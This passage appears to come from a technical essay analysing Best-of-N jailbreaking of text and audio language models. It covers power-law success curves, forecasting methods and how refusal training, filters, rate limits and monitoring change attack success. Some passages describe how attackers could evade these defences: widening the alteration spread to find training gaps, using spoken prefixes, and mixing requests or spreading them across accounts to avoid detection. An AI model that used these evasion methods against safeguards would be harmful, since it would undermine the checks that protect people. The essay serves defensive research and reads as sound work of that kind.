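Hughes and colleagues found that the attack on text kept most of its success when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. The drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Resending unaltered written requests 500 times at temperature 0 had almost no success, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The alterations must therefore have produced versions of the requests that the models comply with by default.

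The researchers also sent successful written jailbreaks again at both temperatures. Their figures for six models average to a reliability of 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. (The caption to their results gives 32% and 47%, which do not match the individual models' figures.) At temperature 0, most jailbreaks worked either nearly every time or almost never, which suggests that roughly a third exploited a real gap and the others had succeeded by luck.

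They did not report this test for audio, where the attack weakened more at temperature 0. Median reliability was about 2%, so luck probably plays a larger part in spoken jailbreaks, at least on the commercial services of 2024. But luck cannot explain all the audio successes either, because the attack also worked very well in Peng and colleagues' tests, which used greedy decoding. On the open models, nearly all of those successes must be recordings that the model answers by default.

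Between these extremes, temperature and alteration interact. Biroli describes the chance that one altered request succeeds as

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

where $\alpha$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, $\eta$ is a barrier that changes with each alteration, and $T$ is the temperature. Both are positive in nearly all cases, and a higher barrier means a smaller chance. Lowering the temperature makes the alteration's barrier count for more. In one set of 30 requests, the average rate of unsafe answers was 9.8% at temperature 1.5, 5.6% at 1 and 3.1% at 0.5. The formula predicted results well between 0.5 and 1.5, but it can't hold all the way down. At temperature 0 it implies that no alteration with a positive barrier ever succeeds, which contradicts the results of both Hughes and Peng.

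### What refusal training would have to remove

The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Each altered recording has its own chance of getting a harmful answer. That chance is close to zero for most recordings and substantial for a few, and a small change to the sound can move a recording from one group to the other.

Training on altered recordings should therefore help more than training on the same number of plain ones, but it has to make the model more likely to refuse altered recordings that were not in the training set. At a success rate of 1.2%, 10,000 random alterations would produce only about 120 harmful answers. The model would already refuse nearly all the others, so they would add little to the training loss. A defender could collect the successes and train on those, but half of them would probably be due to chance in sampling the answer, and learning to refuse only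 those exact recordings would not protect against new ones.

There is some reason to think training could help models refuse altered requests. Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after Alibaba's instruction and safety training, using noise of the same strength. The typical chance that an altered request got an unsafe answer fell from about 49% to 1.2%, and both barriers rose. As far as Biroli describes it, this was ordinary training that did not specifically address noise. But resistance also varied much more between requests after training, so some remained far easier to break than the typical figure suggests.

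Wei and colleagues argue that safety training has to keep pace with a model's abilities, because a model that learns to understand a new kind of input must also learn to refuse harmful requests in that form. An audio-language model trained to refuse harmful requests with the alterations it can follow today may therefore need further training once a better encoder lets it follow more of them.

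## Why success follows a power law

When an attacker draws a new alteration for every attempt, only the average chance of success over all alterations of a request matters. This average is the request's per-attempt success probability, $p$, and the shape of the success curve depends on how $p$ varies across requests.

### The fit and its two parameters

Hughes and colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the attack success rate against the number of attempts, with logarithmic scales on both axes. For many models, and for typed requests, images and speech alike, the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

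$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = a N^{-b}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the left side is 4.6 when the attack succeeds on 1% of requests, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. The parameter $a$ is the left side's value at $N = 1$, so a single attempt has a success rate of $e^{-a}$. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the left side shrinks with more attempts. Ten times as many attempts multiply it by $10^{-b}$.

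For typed requests to GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 49.4% after 100 attempts, 74.4% after 1,000 and 88.7% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.71, 0.30 and 0.12. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduced this value to about two fifths of the previous one, so the exponent $b$ is a little under 0.4.

Hughes and colleagues found that $b$ was similar across many models, while $a$ varied considerably. If two models have the same $b$ but different values of $a$, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's attempts to reach the same success rate. But $b$ still varies between models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, lists fitted values for typed attacks on six models, but none for audio attacks. The values of $a$ run from 2.6 to 6.3, which implies single-attempt success rates from 7% down to 0.2%. The values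 of $b$ run from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. Halving the left side of the formula takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many attempts, which is 15 times for Gemini and 4 times for GPT-4o Mini.

Nor does $b$ belong to the model alone. On every model, altering the requests gave a steeper line than resending them unchanged.

GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downwards from the line, meaning that the attack did better than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large $N$ because human reviewers overruled the grader on some requests after the attack had stopped, not because the attack had reached a limit.

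Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the line could predict later results by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it. For audio, the predictions for 7,200 attempts were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.3 points for images and 4.4 points for text at 10,000 attempts. This is accurate enough to be useful, though the audio forecast covered only about seven times as many attempts as the fit. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually worked very well, partly because the resampling method assumed that requests that had not yet succeeded never would.

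### The puzzle

Schaeffer and colleagues, who include Hughes, point out that a power law is unexpected. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate after $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. The chance of failing every time, $(1-p)^N$, is close to $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small, so it falls exponentially. On logarithmic axes, this curve bends down ever more sharply, but the average over many such requests is a straight line, which is a power law.

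The exponential fall was checked on small language models attempting 128 maths problems and on typed jailbreaking attempts at 159 HarmBench requests. The maths data are more convincing because the models attempted every problem 10,000 times. The jailbreaking runs went in batches of 60 and stopped once an attempt succeeded, so they reveal little about how the success rate for any one request grows with more attempts.

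The answer to the puzzle is that requests differ enormously in $p$. An invented test set of three requests is enough to show the effect:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average | −log(average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 1.0% | 54.7% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 9.5% | 69.8% | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% | 0.13 |
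| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.995% | 99.998% | 0.00002 |

Each request goes from nearly safe to nearly certain to break as attempts increase by a few factors of ten, but the number of attempts this takes differs between requests. From 100 to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase multiplies the last column by 0.60, as a power law with $b = 0.22$ would. Beyond 10,000 attempts, only the hardest request is left, so the average falls exponentially, as that request's curve does.

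### How the hardest requests set the exponent

With many requests, the spread of $p$ can be described by a density $f(p)$, a curve whose area between any two values is the share of requests in that range. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is then

$$1 - \text{attack success rate}(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if $f(p)$ behaves like $C p^{b-1}$ near zero, with $C$ and $b$ positive, the success curve approaches a power law with exponent $b$.

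When $N$ is large, $(1-p)^N$ is negligible unless $p$ is about $1/N$ or smaller. Only the part of the density near zero matters, so $C p^{b-1}$ can stand in for $f(p)$ and $e^{-pN}$ for $(1-p)^N$. Substituting $u = pN$ takes $N$ out of the integral:

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-pN}\,dp = C N^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for the gamma function, which is defined by the middle integral:

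$$\Gamma(b) = \int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

It extends factorials to numbers between the integers, so that $\Gamma(4) = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$, while $\Gamma(0.3)$ is about 2.99. For a given $b$ it is simply a constant. Finally, when the unbroken share $x$ is small, $-\log(1-x)$ is close to $x$, which gives

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

So the $a$ of the fitted line corresponds to $C\,\Gamma(b)$.

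$N$ attempts break most requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ and few of those with $p$ well below it. The share of requests with $p$ below a small value $x$ is $Cx^b/b$, so dividing $x$ by ten divides that share by $10^b$. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore breaks nine tenths of the remaining requests if $b = 1$, but only half of them if $b = 0.3$, because many requests then have $p$ close to zero.

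Conversely, if the success curve approaches $A N^{-b}$, the density near zero must behave like $\frac{A}{\Gamma(b)}p^{b-1}$, as long as it does not oscillate wildly there and no group of requests has $p$ exactly equal to zero. The theorem as printed also requires the density to be continuous at zero, but when $b$ is below 1 the density grows without limit there, so the condition can only mean continuity just above zero. The condition that no group has $p = 0$ matters for any defence, because attacks on those requests would never succeed and the curve would stop short of 100%.

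### A worked curve

Take the density $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$ on the interval from 0 to 1. Here $b = 0.3$ and $C = 0.3$, so $C\,\Gamma(b)$ is about 0.897.

| Attempts | Attack success rate | −log(attack success rate) | $0.897\,N^{-0.3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.5% | 0.255 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 0.058 | 0.057 |

The unbroken share halves each time, from 22.5% to 11.3% to 5.7%, and matches the last column almost exactly. The negative logarithm takes longer to converge, so measuring its slope between 100 and 1,000 attempts would give an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.30.

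The gap is wider at lower success rates. After 7,200 attempts, Best-of-N jailbreaking with audio had succeeded on 59% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the unbroken share was 0.41, while the negative logarithm of the success rate was 0.53. The theorem describes behavior once nearly every request has been broken, and the audio runs on the commercial models ended well before that. It makes the straight lines observed in those runs plausible but does not strictly explain them.

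### Where the power law fails

The curve has a different form at small $N$. While $pN$ is well below 1 for every request, $1-(1-p)^N$ is close to $pN$, so the attack success rate is nearly proportional to the number of attempts. In this range, the slope on the logarithmic plot is 1 divided by the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is 0.22 when 1% of requests have succeeded and 0.43 when 10% have. These values are within or close to the range of the published exponents, but they can't be used to estimate how many very hard requests there are. A short run against a well-defended model could easily produce a believable $b$ for this reason alone.

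At large $N$, a finite set of requests eventually has none left unbroken. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B was the only model in their comparison that didn't follow a power law. Its success curve rose faster than any power law because every request broke within the budget, leaving no very hard ones to slow the average.

However, Hughes and colleagues put this attack's success rate at 94%, and the Llama curve that levelled off is theirs. The most likely explanation is that Schaeffer and colleagues used the automatic verdicts and Hughes and colleagues used the human-reviewed ones. If so, the same attempts produced a curve that plunges under automatic grading and flattens after human review.

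Even if a grader rarely mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer, enough attempts will push the measured success rate to 100%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests many times seemed to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a stricter language-model judge and 42% with an informal reading by hand.

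Biroli doubts that there is a power law at all. In a run with 10,000 random alterations of each written request, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts and never levelled off. Early, nearly proportional growth would produce the low starting value. Biroli attributes the steep end to the limited number of requests in the test set, not to the model. Once $N$ passes $1/p$ for the hardest request, that request alone determines the curve, which then falls exponentially.

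Hughes and colleagues' own data also leave room for doubt. They noticed that the number of attempts needed to break a request was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many requests breaking between 100 and 1,000 attempts as between 1,000 and 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if $p$ is spread this way between two positive limits, the curve ends in an exponential fall. Over a limited range, such a curve is hard to distinguish from a power law. The three invented requests above are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale but still gave a straight line from 100 to 10,000 attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate for typed requests rose by 18 percentage points from 100 to 1,000 attempts and by 20 from 1,000 to 10,000, which is about what an even logarithmic spread would produce.

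The power law therefore summarizes the measured range well. There is much less reason to trust it far beyond that range, or to conclude, as Hughes and colleagues tentatively do, that enough attempts may get a model to comply with any request.

### Estimating risk from fewer attempts

Running thousands of attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict the curve from a small sample. This is difficult mainly because the requests that matter most at large $N$ never succeed in the sample. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, its $p$ could be 0.005 or one in a billion.

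Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by fitting one distribution to all the requests. They can't measure $p$ for requests without a success, but they can count them, and the fitted distribution has to match their share of the total. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from drawing a straight line through the success curve. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy.

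Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method consistently underestimated success at large $N$. They instead assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, and choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable. They also devote a larger share of the attempts to the requests with the fewest successes so far. Their predictions were more accurate than those of either older method on maths, programming and jailbreaking data.

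Kazdan and colleagues also criticise straight-line fits in general. The points on a success curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. Both objections apply to the fit of Hughes and colleagues. A third objection, that the fitted line can predict success rates above 100%, does not apply, because Hughes and colleagues model the negative logarithm of the success rate as $aN^{-b}$, which can never be negative. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues print takes one logarithm of the success rate where Hughes and colleagues take two, so their comparison is weak evidence of how well the original fit would have done.

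The beta distribution also leads to a simple forecasting rule. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. They estimate $b$, which equals the first parameter of the beta distribution, from $n$ attempts per request, and then scale down the share of requests still unbroken:

$$\text{attack success rate}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-\text{attack success rate}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

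If 100 attempts break half the requests and $b$ is 0.3, the rule predicts that 1,000 attempts will break 75%. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points in tests with three attacks on text, two models and two automatic judges. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true $p$ gave an average error of 12.04 points, because it counted every request without a success as unbreakable.

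Of the three attacks, the text version of Best-of-N jailbreaking was the hardest to predict. Its four forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 points, and the worst was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The choice of judge made a larger difference than these errors, since the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

Feng, Liu and colleagues also found that the exponent depends heavily on the attack. Against GPT-4.1 Mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaks, but overtook it within 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. (In one passage they associate a small exponent with rapidly growing risk. Their own formula implies the opposite: with a smaller $b$, extra attempts help the attacker less.)

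Their analysis also includes a correction for small samples, which replaces $N$ with $N + \beta + (b-1)/2$, where $\beta$ is the second parameter of the beta distribution. The plain power law therefore holds only once $N$ is well above $\beta$. If the average $p$ is 1% and $b$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is about 30, and a run of 20 or 50 attempts would be too short to show the final slope.

All these methods assume that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Best-of-N jailbreaking fits this assumption well. An attacker who learns from failed attempts violates it, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which 100 attempts used the same encoded request, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, so almost nothing varied between them. It recommends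 dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by $N$. A result near 1 means the attempts were different, and a much lower one means the stated $N$ is misleading.

Other measures of risk depend on other parts of the distribution. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how often an attack works on all of $k$ attempts, which is the average of $p^k$ and depends on the requests that break most easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the worst that might happen when a model receives millions of different queries. It extrapolates from the ten queries most likely to draw the unwanted behaviour, so its forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set. The exponent in Best-of-N jailbreaking is also sensitive to the test set, because a handful of very hard requests can determine it.

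## How a defence can change the success curve

The success curve depends only on how the per-attempt success probability $p$ varies across requests, so a defence can change the curve only by changing the values of $p$. It could lower every $p$ by the same factor, lower small values proportionally more than large ones, or bring $p$ to zero for some requests. The results below are derived from the model of $p$ in the previous section, not measured.

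Biroli calls $-\log p$ a request's effective barrier. A barrier of 2.3 means $p = 0.1$, and one of 6.9 means $p = 0.001$. Multiplying every $p$ by the same factor adds a constant to every barrier, while raising every $p$ to the same power multiplies every barrier by that power. If $p$ is zero, the barrier is infinite.

### Every p falls by the same factor

Suppose a defence multiplies every $p$ by $c$, a number between 0 and 1. The requests that now lie below a small value $x$ are those that used to lie below $x/c$. Their share was $Cx^b/b$ for the old values and is $C(x/c)^b/b$ for the new ones, which is $c^{-b}$ times as large. The density near zero keeps its shape, with $Cc^{-b}$ in place of $C$, and the power-law theorem gives

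$$\text{unbroken share} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,c^{-b}N^{-b} = C\,\Gamma(b)\,(cN)^{-b}$$

A defence that shifts the curve changes the parameter $a$ to $a\,c^{-b}$ and leaves the exponent $b$ the same. $N$ attempts on the defended model then have the same success rate as $cN$ attempts had before, so the attacker needs $1/c$ times as many attempts.

An appendix to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* gives an example in which $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and some maximum $\beta$. The negative logarithm of the success rate then approaches $1/(\beta N)$, so cutting $\beta$ to a tenth has the same effect as cutting $N$ to a tenth.

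The result holds even without a power law. When $cp$ is small, $(1-cp)^N$ is close to $e^{-cpN}$, so $c$ and $N$ matter only through their product. The same is true in Biroli's model, which has no fixed exponent.

However, how much a shift lowers the success rate depends on the exponent. Once most requests have been broken, a tenfold shift multiplies the share still unbroken by ten if $b = 1$, but only doubles it if $b = 0.3$.

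### Small values fall more than large ones

Suppose a defence changes every $p$ to $p^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ above 1. If $\gamma = 2$, a $p$ of 0.1 falls tenfold to 0.01, while a $p$ of 0.001 falls a thousandfold to 0.000001.

The requests now below $x$ are those that used to lie below $x^{1/\gamma}$, so their share is $Cx^{b/\gamma}/b$. The power of $x$ has changed from $b$ to $b/\gamma$, and so has the exponent of the success curve:

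$$\text{unbroken share} \approx \frac{C}{\gamma}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)N^{-b/\gamma}$$

This actually flattens the curve, so the attacker cannot compensate by multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. With $\gamma = 2$, a request that used to take about 1,000 attempts takes about a million, and one that used to take 10,000 takes about 100 million.

### Some requests reach zero

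If a defence brings $p$ to zero for a share $s$ of requests, chosen without regard to how hard they were before, and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{attack success rate}_{\text{new}}(N) = (1-s)\times\text{attack success rate}_{\text{old}}(N)$$

The curve climbs towards $1-s$ and stops there. On the logarithmic plot, the straight line bends until it is horizontal.

Refusal training alone cannot make $p$ exactly zero at temperature 1. The sampling formula gives every token a positive probability, so every harmful answer has one too. An exact zero requires something else, such as a setting that discards unlikely tokens, a temperature of 0, or a separate program that blocks the answer. In practice, though, a $p$ of one in a trillion is as good as zero, because nobody will make a trillion attempts.

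It is much harder to tell from an experiment that a request's $p$ has reached zero. When Hughes and colleagues made forecasts from 1,000 attempts, their standard method assumed that any request still unbroken would never break. They also tried giving each unbroken request a small random $p$, as low as about a thirtieth of the smallest value they had estimated for any broken request. For typed requests, this cut the forecasting error from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For requests shown as images, it overestimated success by 32 points on Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some unbroken requests must have been close to breaking and others very far from it, but the results couldn't distinguish them because every attempt had failed.

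Biroli treats an unbroken request as having a barrier of at least a certain height. Dropping these requests would have lowered the average barrier for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.75 to 2.05, making the model look weaker than it was. Treating their barriers as infinite would have made it look stronger than it was.

### The curves compared

The invented test set from the previous section, with density $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, shows how much these differences matter:

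| Defence | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 88.7% | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| Every $p$ multiplied by 0.1 | 2.3% | 77.5% | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| Every $p$ squared | 13.0% | 66.9% | 76.6% | 88.3% |
| $p$ set to zero for 40% of requests | 13.8% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 59.1% |

In a conventional test with one attempt per request, multiplying every $p$ by 0.1 looks like by far the best defence. The ranking has reversed by 100 attempts, when the success rate is 55% with that defence, 53% with every $p$ squared, and 46% with $p$ set to zero for 40% of requests. The gaps are wider at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

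A defence can also help less than one that shifts the curve. Squaring every $p$ helps most with requests that the model already refused almost every time, and ordinary refusal training gives little reward for improving those. As an extreme case, suppose training lowers every $p$ above 0.001 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. In the invented test set, the success rate for a single attempt falls from 23.1% to 0.09%, a 250-fold improvement. After 1,000 attempts it is 57.5% instead of 88.7%. After 10,000 it is 94.3%, the same as with no defence, because a request with $p = 0.001$ almost always succeeds within that many attempts. Real training would not change $p$ so uniformly, but any method that mostly lowers the high values of $p$ will push results in this direction.

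Biroli also concludes that, for the same average barrier, a wider spread makes a model easier to break in a few attempts and harder to break in many, because a few very high barriers remain long after the rest have been broken. A tight cluster of high barriers is therefore not always the best aim for a defender.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly lower fitted average barrier than Qwen2.5-3B (2.75 against 3.07) but a much wider spread (standard deviation 1.89 against 0.55). With those values, Biroli's model implies that a single attempt succeeds on about 20% of requests for Llama and 5% for Qwen, but that after 1,000 attempts about 1.5% of requests have still not succeeded on Llama and practically none on Qwen. This does not show which model is safer, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each one and the automatic grader was unreliable.

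A defender might reasonably object that a wide spread is not desirable for its own sake if the requests with low barriers are the most dangerous ones. The success curve counts every request equally, so it cannot be used to answer that objection.

### Training on part of the augmentation space

Augmentation-based safety training can include only some of the recordings an attacker might make. Let $w$ be the share of the attacker's random draws that training covers, and suppose the model now refuses all of those. Before training, a request's $p$ was an average over both kinds of draw:

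$$p = w\,p_{\text{covered}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{uncovered}}$$

After training, only the second term remains. If successes were spread evenly, $p_{\text{uncovered}}$ equals the original $p$, and the new value is $(1-w)p$. Covering 99% of draws therefore lowers every $p$ a hundredfold. This only shifts the curve, so an attacker needs about a hundred times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. In the invented test set, the success rate after 10,000 attempts drops from 94.3% to 77.5%, but it returns to 94.3% after a million attempts.

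So the share of draws that training doesn't cover limits how much it can help, however well it works on the rest. Covering 90% of draws can raise the number of attempts an attacker needs at most tenfold, and covering 99.9% at most a thousandfold. If training covers 99% of draws but a tenth of the successes among them survive, then $c = 0.01 + 0.099 = 0.109$, and the attacker needs only about nine times as many attempts.

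The exponent also stays at $b$ if training leaves a different fraction $c$ of each request's successes, as long as $c$ is unrelated to how hard the request was and the average of $c^{-b}$ is finite. The unbroken share is then multiplied by that average. For example, if half the requests have $c = 0.1$ and half have $c = 0.001$, the final part of the curve looks as if every request needed about 210 times as many attempts.

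A ceiling appears instead when some requests have all their successes inside the covered region. This is less likely the more scattered the successes are. Suppose a request's successful recordings form $k$ small pockets, placed at random among the possible alterations. Training that covers 99% of the space removes all of them with probability $0.99^k$. This probability is 99% for one pocket, 90% for ten, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand.

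Most of the evidence on Gemini suggests that successful recordings lie in many pockets, since small changes to a successful recording usually made it fail and the strengths of the six effects barely predicted success. A shift in the success curve is therefore more likely if training works only near the recordings it included. A ceiling is more plausible if the model learns to recognise a harmful request however it sounds, because its refusals would then extend well beyond those recordings.

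#### When the attacker changes the draws

Coverage also depends on the attacker's choices. If training covers 99% of draws and the attacker samples only from the other 1%, each attempt succeeds with probability $p_{\text{uncovered}}$. If successes are spread evenly across draws, this equals the original $p$, and the hundredfold shift in the success curve disappears.

The attacker first has to find that uncovered 1%, but the training makes this easier. Before training, successful alterations show almost no pattern. Afterwards, they all come from the uncovered region, so an attacker could work out from a handful what they have in common, such as an unusually high speed or an unfamiliar piece of music. The attacker could collect these successes on the easiest requests and then use the same kind of alteration on harder ones.

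An attacker may find the gap by accident, just by changing one setting. Suppose training covers every recording in which all six random numbers lie between −0.785 and 0.785. With the published spread of $\sigma = 0.25$, that range includes 99% of draws. If the attacker doubles $\sigma$ to 0.5, it includes only 48%, and the largest possible shift falls from a hundredfold to about twofold. Hughes and colleagues found the wider spread less effective than 0.25 on an untrained model, but it could be much less effective and still be worth using against a model trained this way.

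### Filters and the slope

Soon after the release of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* in 2024, someone asked the researchers online whether any defence changed the exponent. They expected classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but thought adversarial training on Best-of-N attacks might not. They planned to study how different defences affect the slope.

Their doubt about training came from many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. As the number of examples grows, the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful response falls along a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced this pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. Adversarial training had lowered that attack's curve without changing its slope. The comparison with Best-of-N jailbreaking is suggestive but loose,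 because each added example makes a harmful response more likely within a single attempt, whereas each Best-of-N attempt is a fresh draw with the same $p$, and its power law comes from averaging over requests.

The expectation about classifiers is reasonable, but adding one does not guarantee the expected effect. Suppose a filter misses one harmful answer in 100, at random and equally often for every request. An attempt then succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses the answer, so $p$ becomes $0.01p$. This is the same shift that training on 99% of draws produces.

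The slope changes only if the filter's mistakes depend on the request. If the filter blocks some requests every time, those requests have $p = 0$ and the curve has a ceiling. According to *Depth, Not Breadth*, such a filter returns the same fixed refusal to every blocked attempt, so repeating the same input yields no new information.

Best-of-N jailbreaking changes the input on each attempt, so the kind of filter matters. A filter that classifies the audio directly receives a different recording each time and may eventually miss one. A filter that classifies a transcript should be more consistent, because it receives nearly the same words each time as long as the speech recogniser can still transcribe the altered audio. A filter on the model's answers falls somewhere in between, because the wording varies at temperature 1 but the dangerous content may not.

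Filters could also produce the squared curve. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability $p$, and a filter lets that answer through with the same probability. If the two fail independently on each attempt, both fail with probability $p^2$. This requires the same requests to be hard to get past both. Some evidence suggests that difficulty carries over between models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked typed requests by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. For human-voiced requests, the correlation in difficulty between the two Gemini models was 0.58. But these were all language models deciding whether to answer, and different requests may be hard to get past a classifier.

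### What a shift is worth

Hughes and colleagues calculated the cost of their attack on typed requests at 2024 prices, including the model that graded the answers. For GPT-4o, the totals were:

| Attempts per request | Attack success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.4% | $8.66 |
| 1,000 | 74.4% | $86.60 |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | $866 |

A hundredfold shift would have raised the price of the first result from $8.66 to $866, which would put off a casual user but not a criminal group or a government. The attack was still affordable on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is naturally more resistant. Reaching a 49.7% success rate took 10,000 attempts and cost $3,428, about 400 times what a similar rate cost on GPT-4o.

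These figures are rough and probably too high. They rise in proportion to the number of attempts, although the attack makes no further attempts at a request once one succeeds. For the cheaper models, the grader accounted for 95% of the cost, and an attacker could use a cheaper grader. The prices are also two years old, and spoken requests cost more. The scaling is still informative, because a fixed shift no longer raises the attacker's costs once the price of an attempt falls by the same factor.

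Flattening is worth far more. Feng, Liu and colleagues rearranged their forecasting rule to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a target success rate:

$$N_{\text{target}} \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{attack success rate}(n)}{1-\text{target}}\right)^{1/b}$$

For typed requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a forecast based on 200 attempts per request put 95% success at 466 attempts. It actually took 484. According to this formula, halving the share of requests that no attempt has broken takes 10 times as many attempts when $b = 0.3$ and 100 times as many when $b = 0.15$.

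In the invented test set, reaching 94.3% success takes 10,000 attempts without a defence, 100,000 after a tenfold shift, and about 130 million if every $p$ is squared. At the GPT-4o rate, these attempts would cost $866, $8,660 and about $11 million. If $p$ is zero for 40% of requests, success can't exceed 60%, so no amount of spending would reach 94.3%.

#### Limits on attempts

A shift becomes much more valuable if the provider limits how often someone can try. Consider a hundredfold shift and a limit of 100 attempts per request, again in the invented test set:

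| | No shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts allowed | 94.3% | 77.5% |
| 100 attempts allowed | 77.5% | 18% |

Either measure alone leaves the attacker with a 77.5% success rate, but together they reduce it to 18%. When $p$ and the number of attempts are both small, the success rate is nearly proportional to each, so lowering $p$ reduces successful attacks by almost the same proportion. With many attempts, most requests still succeed despite the lower $p$.

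An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. A hundredfold shift then means a hundred times as many accounts. If each one requires a payment card or proof of identity, opening them may be harder than paying for a hundred times as many answers.

Monitoring works in a similar way. Suppose that after each failed attempt, the provider notices the attack and closes the account with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

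$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

Suppose each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and probability $d$ of getting the account blocked. If both are 0.001, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the defence makes $p$ a hundred times smaller, that chance falls to about 1%, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average instead of two. Without monitoring, the attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. Best-of-N jailbreaking should be fairly easy to notice, because it produces long runs of refusals to recordings with almost the same words, but an attacker could mix in harmless requests or spread the attempts over many accounts and weeks.

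Limits on attempts should count answers as well as recordings. In Biroli's experiments, sampling several answers to one altered request was about as effective as altering the request anew each time, when the number of answers was small. Returns diminished at roughly 8 answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Gemma 2. If a service lets users request several answers to one recording, a limit on recordings alone would allow many more attempts than intended.

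A better attack can also cancel a shift. The spoken prefixes that Hughes and colleagues found cut the attempts needed on the two Gemini models more than 200-fold on average. If they worked equally well after training, they would more than offset a hundredfold shift, and an attacker might succeed within a limit on attempts that had seemed safe.

None of these limits apply to models that anyone can download, such as Voxtral or Qwen2.5-Omni. Someone running such a model on their own computer has no account to lose and can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, so a shift in the success curve only adds computing time.

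## How refusal training on altered audio is done

No published work describes a complete procedure for augmentation-based safety training, but researchers already use most of its parts. Several groups have trained audio-language models on synthetic harmful speech, and others have trained text models to respond to a disguised request as they would to the plain one. Combining these techniques gives a fairly definite method and shows where it is likely to work poorly.

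### Building the training set

1. Collect harmful requests and write a harmless counterpart for each.
2. Have many speakers, human or synthetic, read both.
3. Each time a recording comes up in training, draw a random augmentation and apply it.
4. Pair the altered harmful recording with a refusal, and the equally altered harmless one with a normal answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

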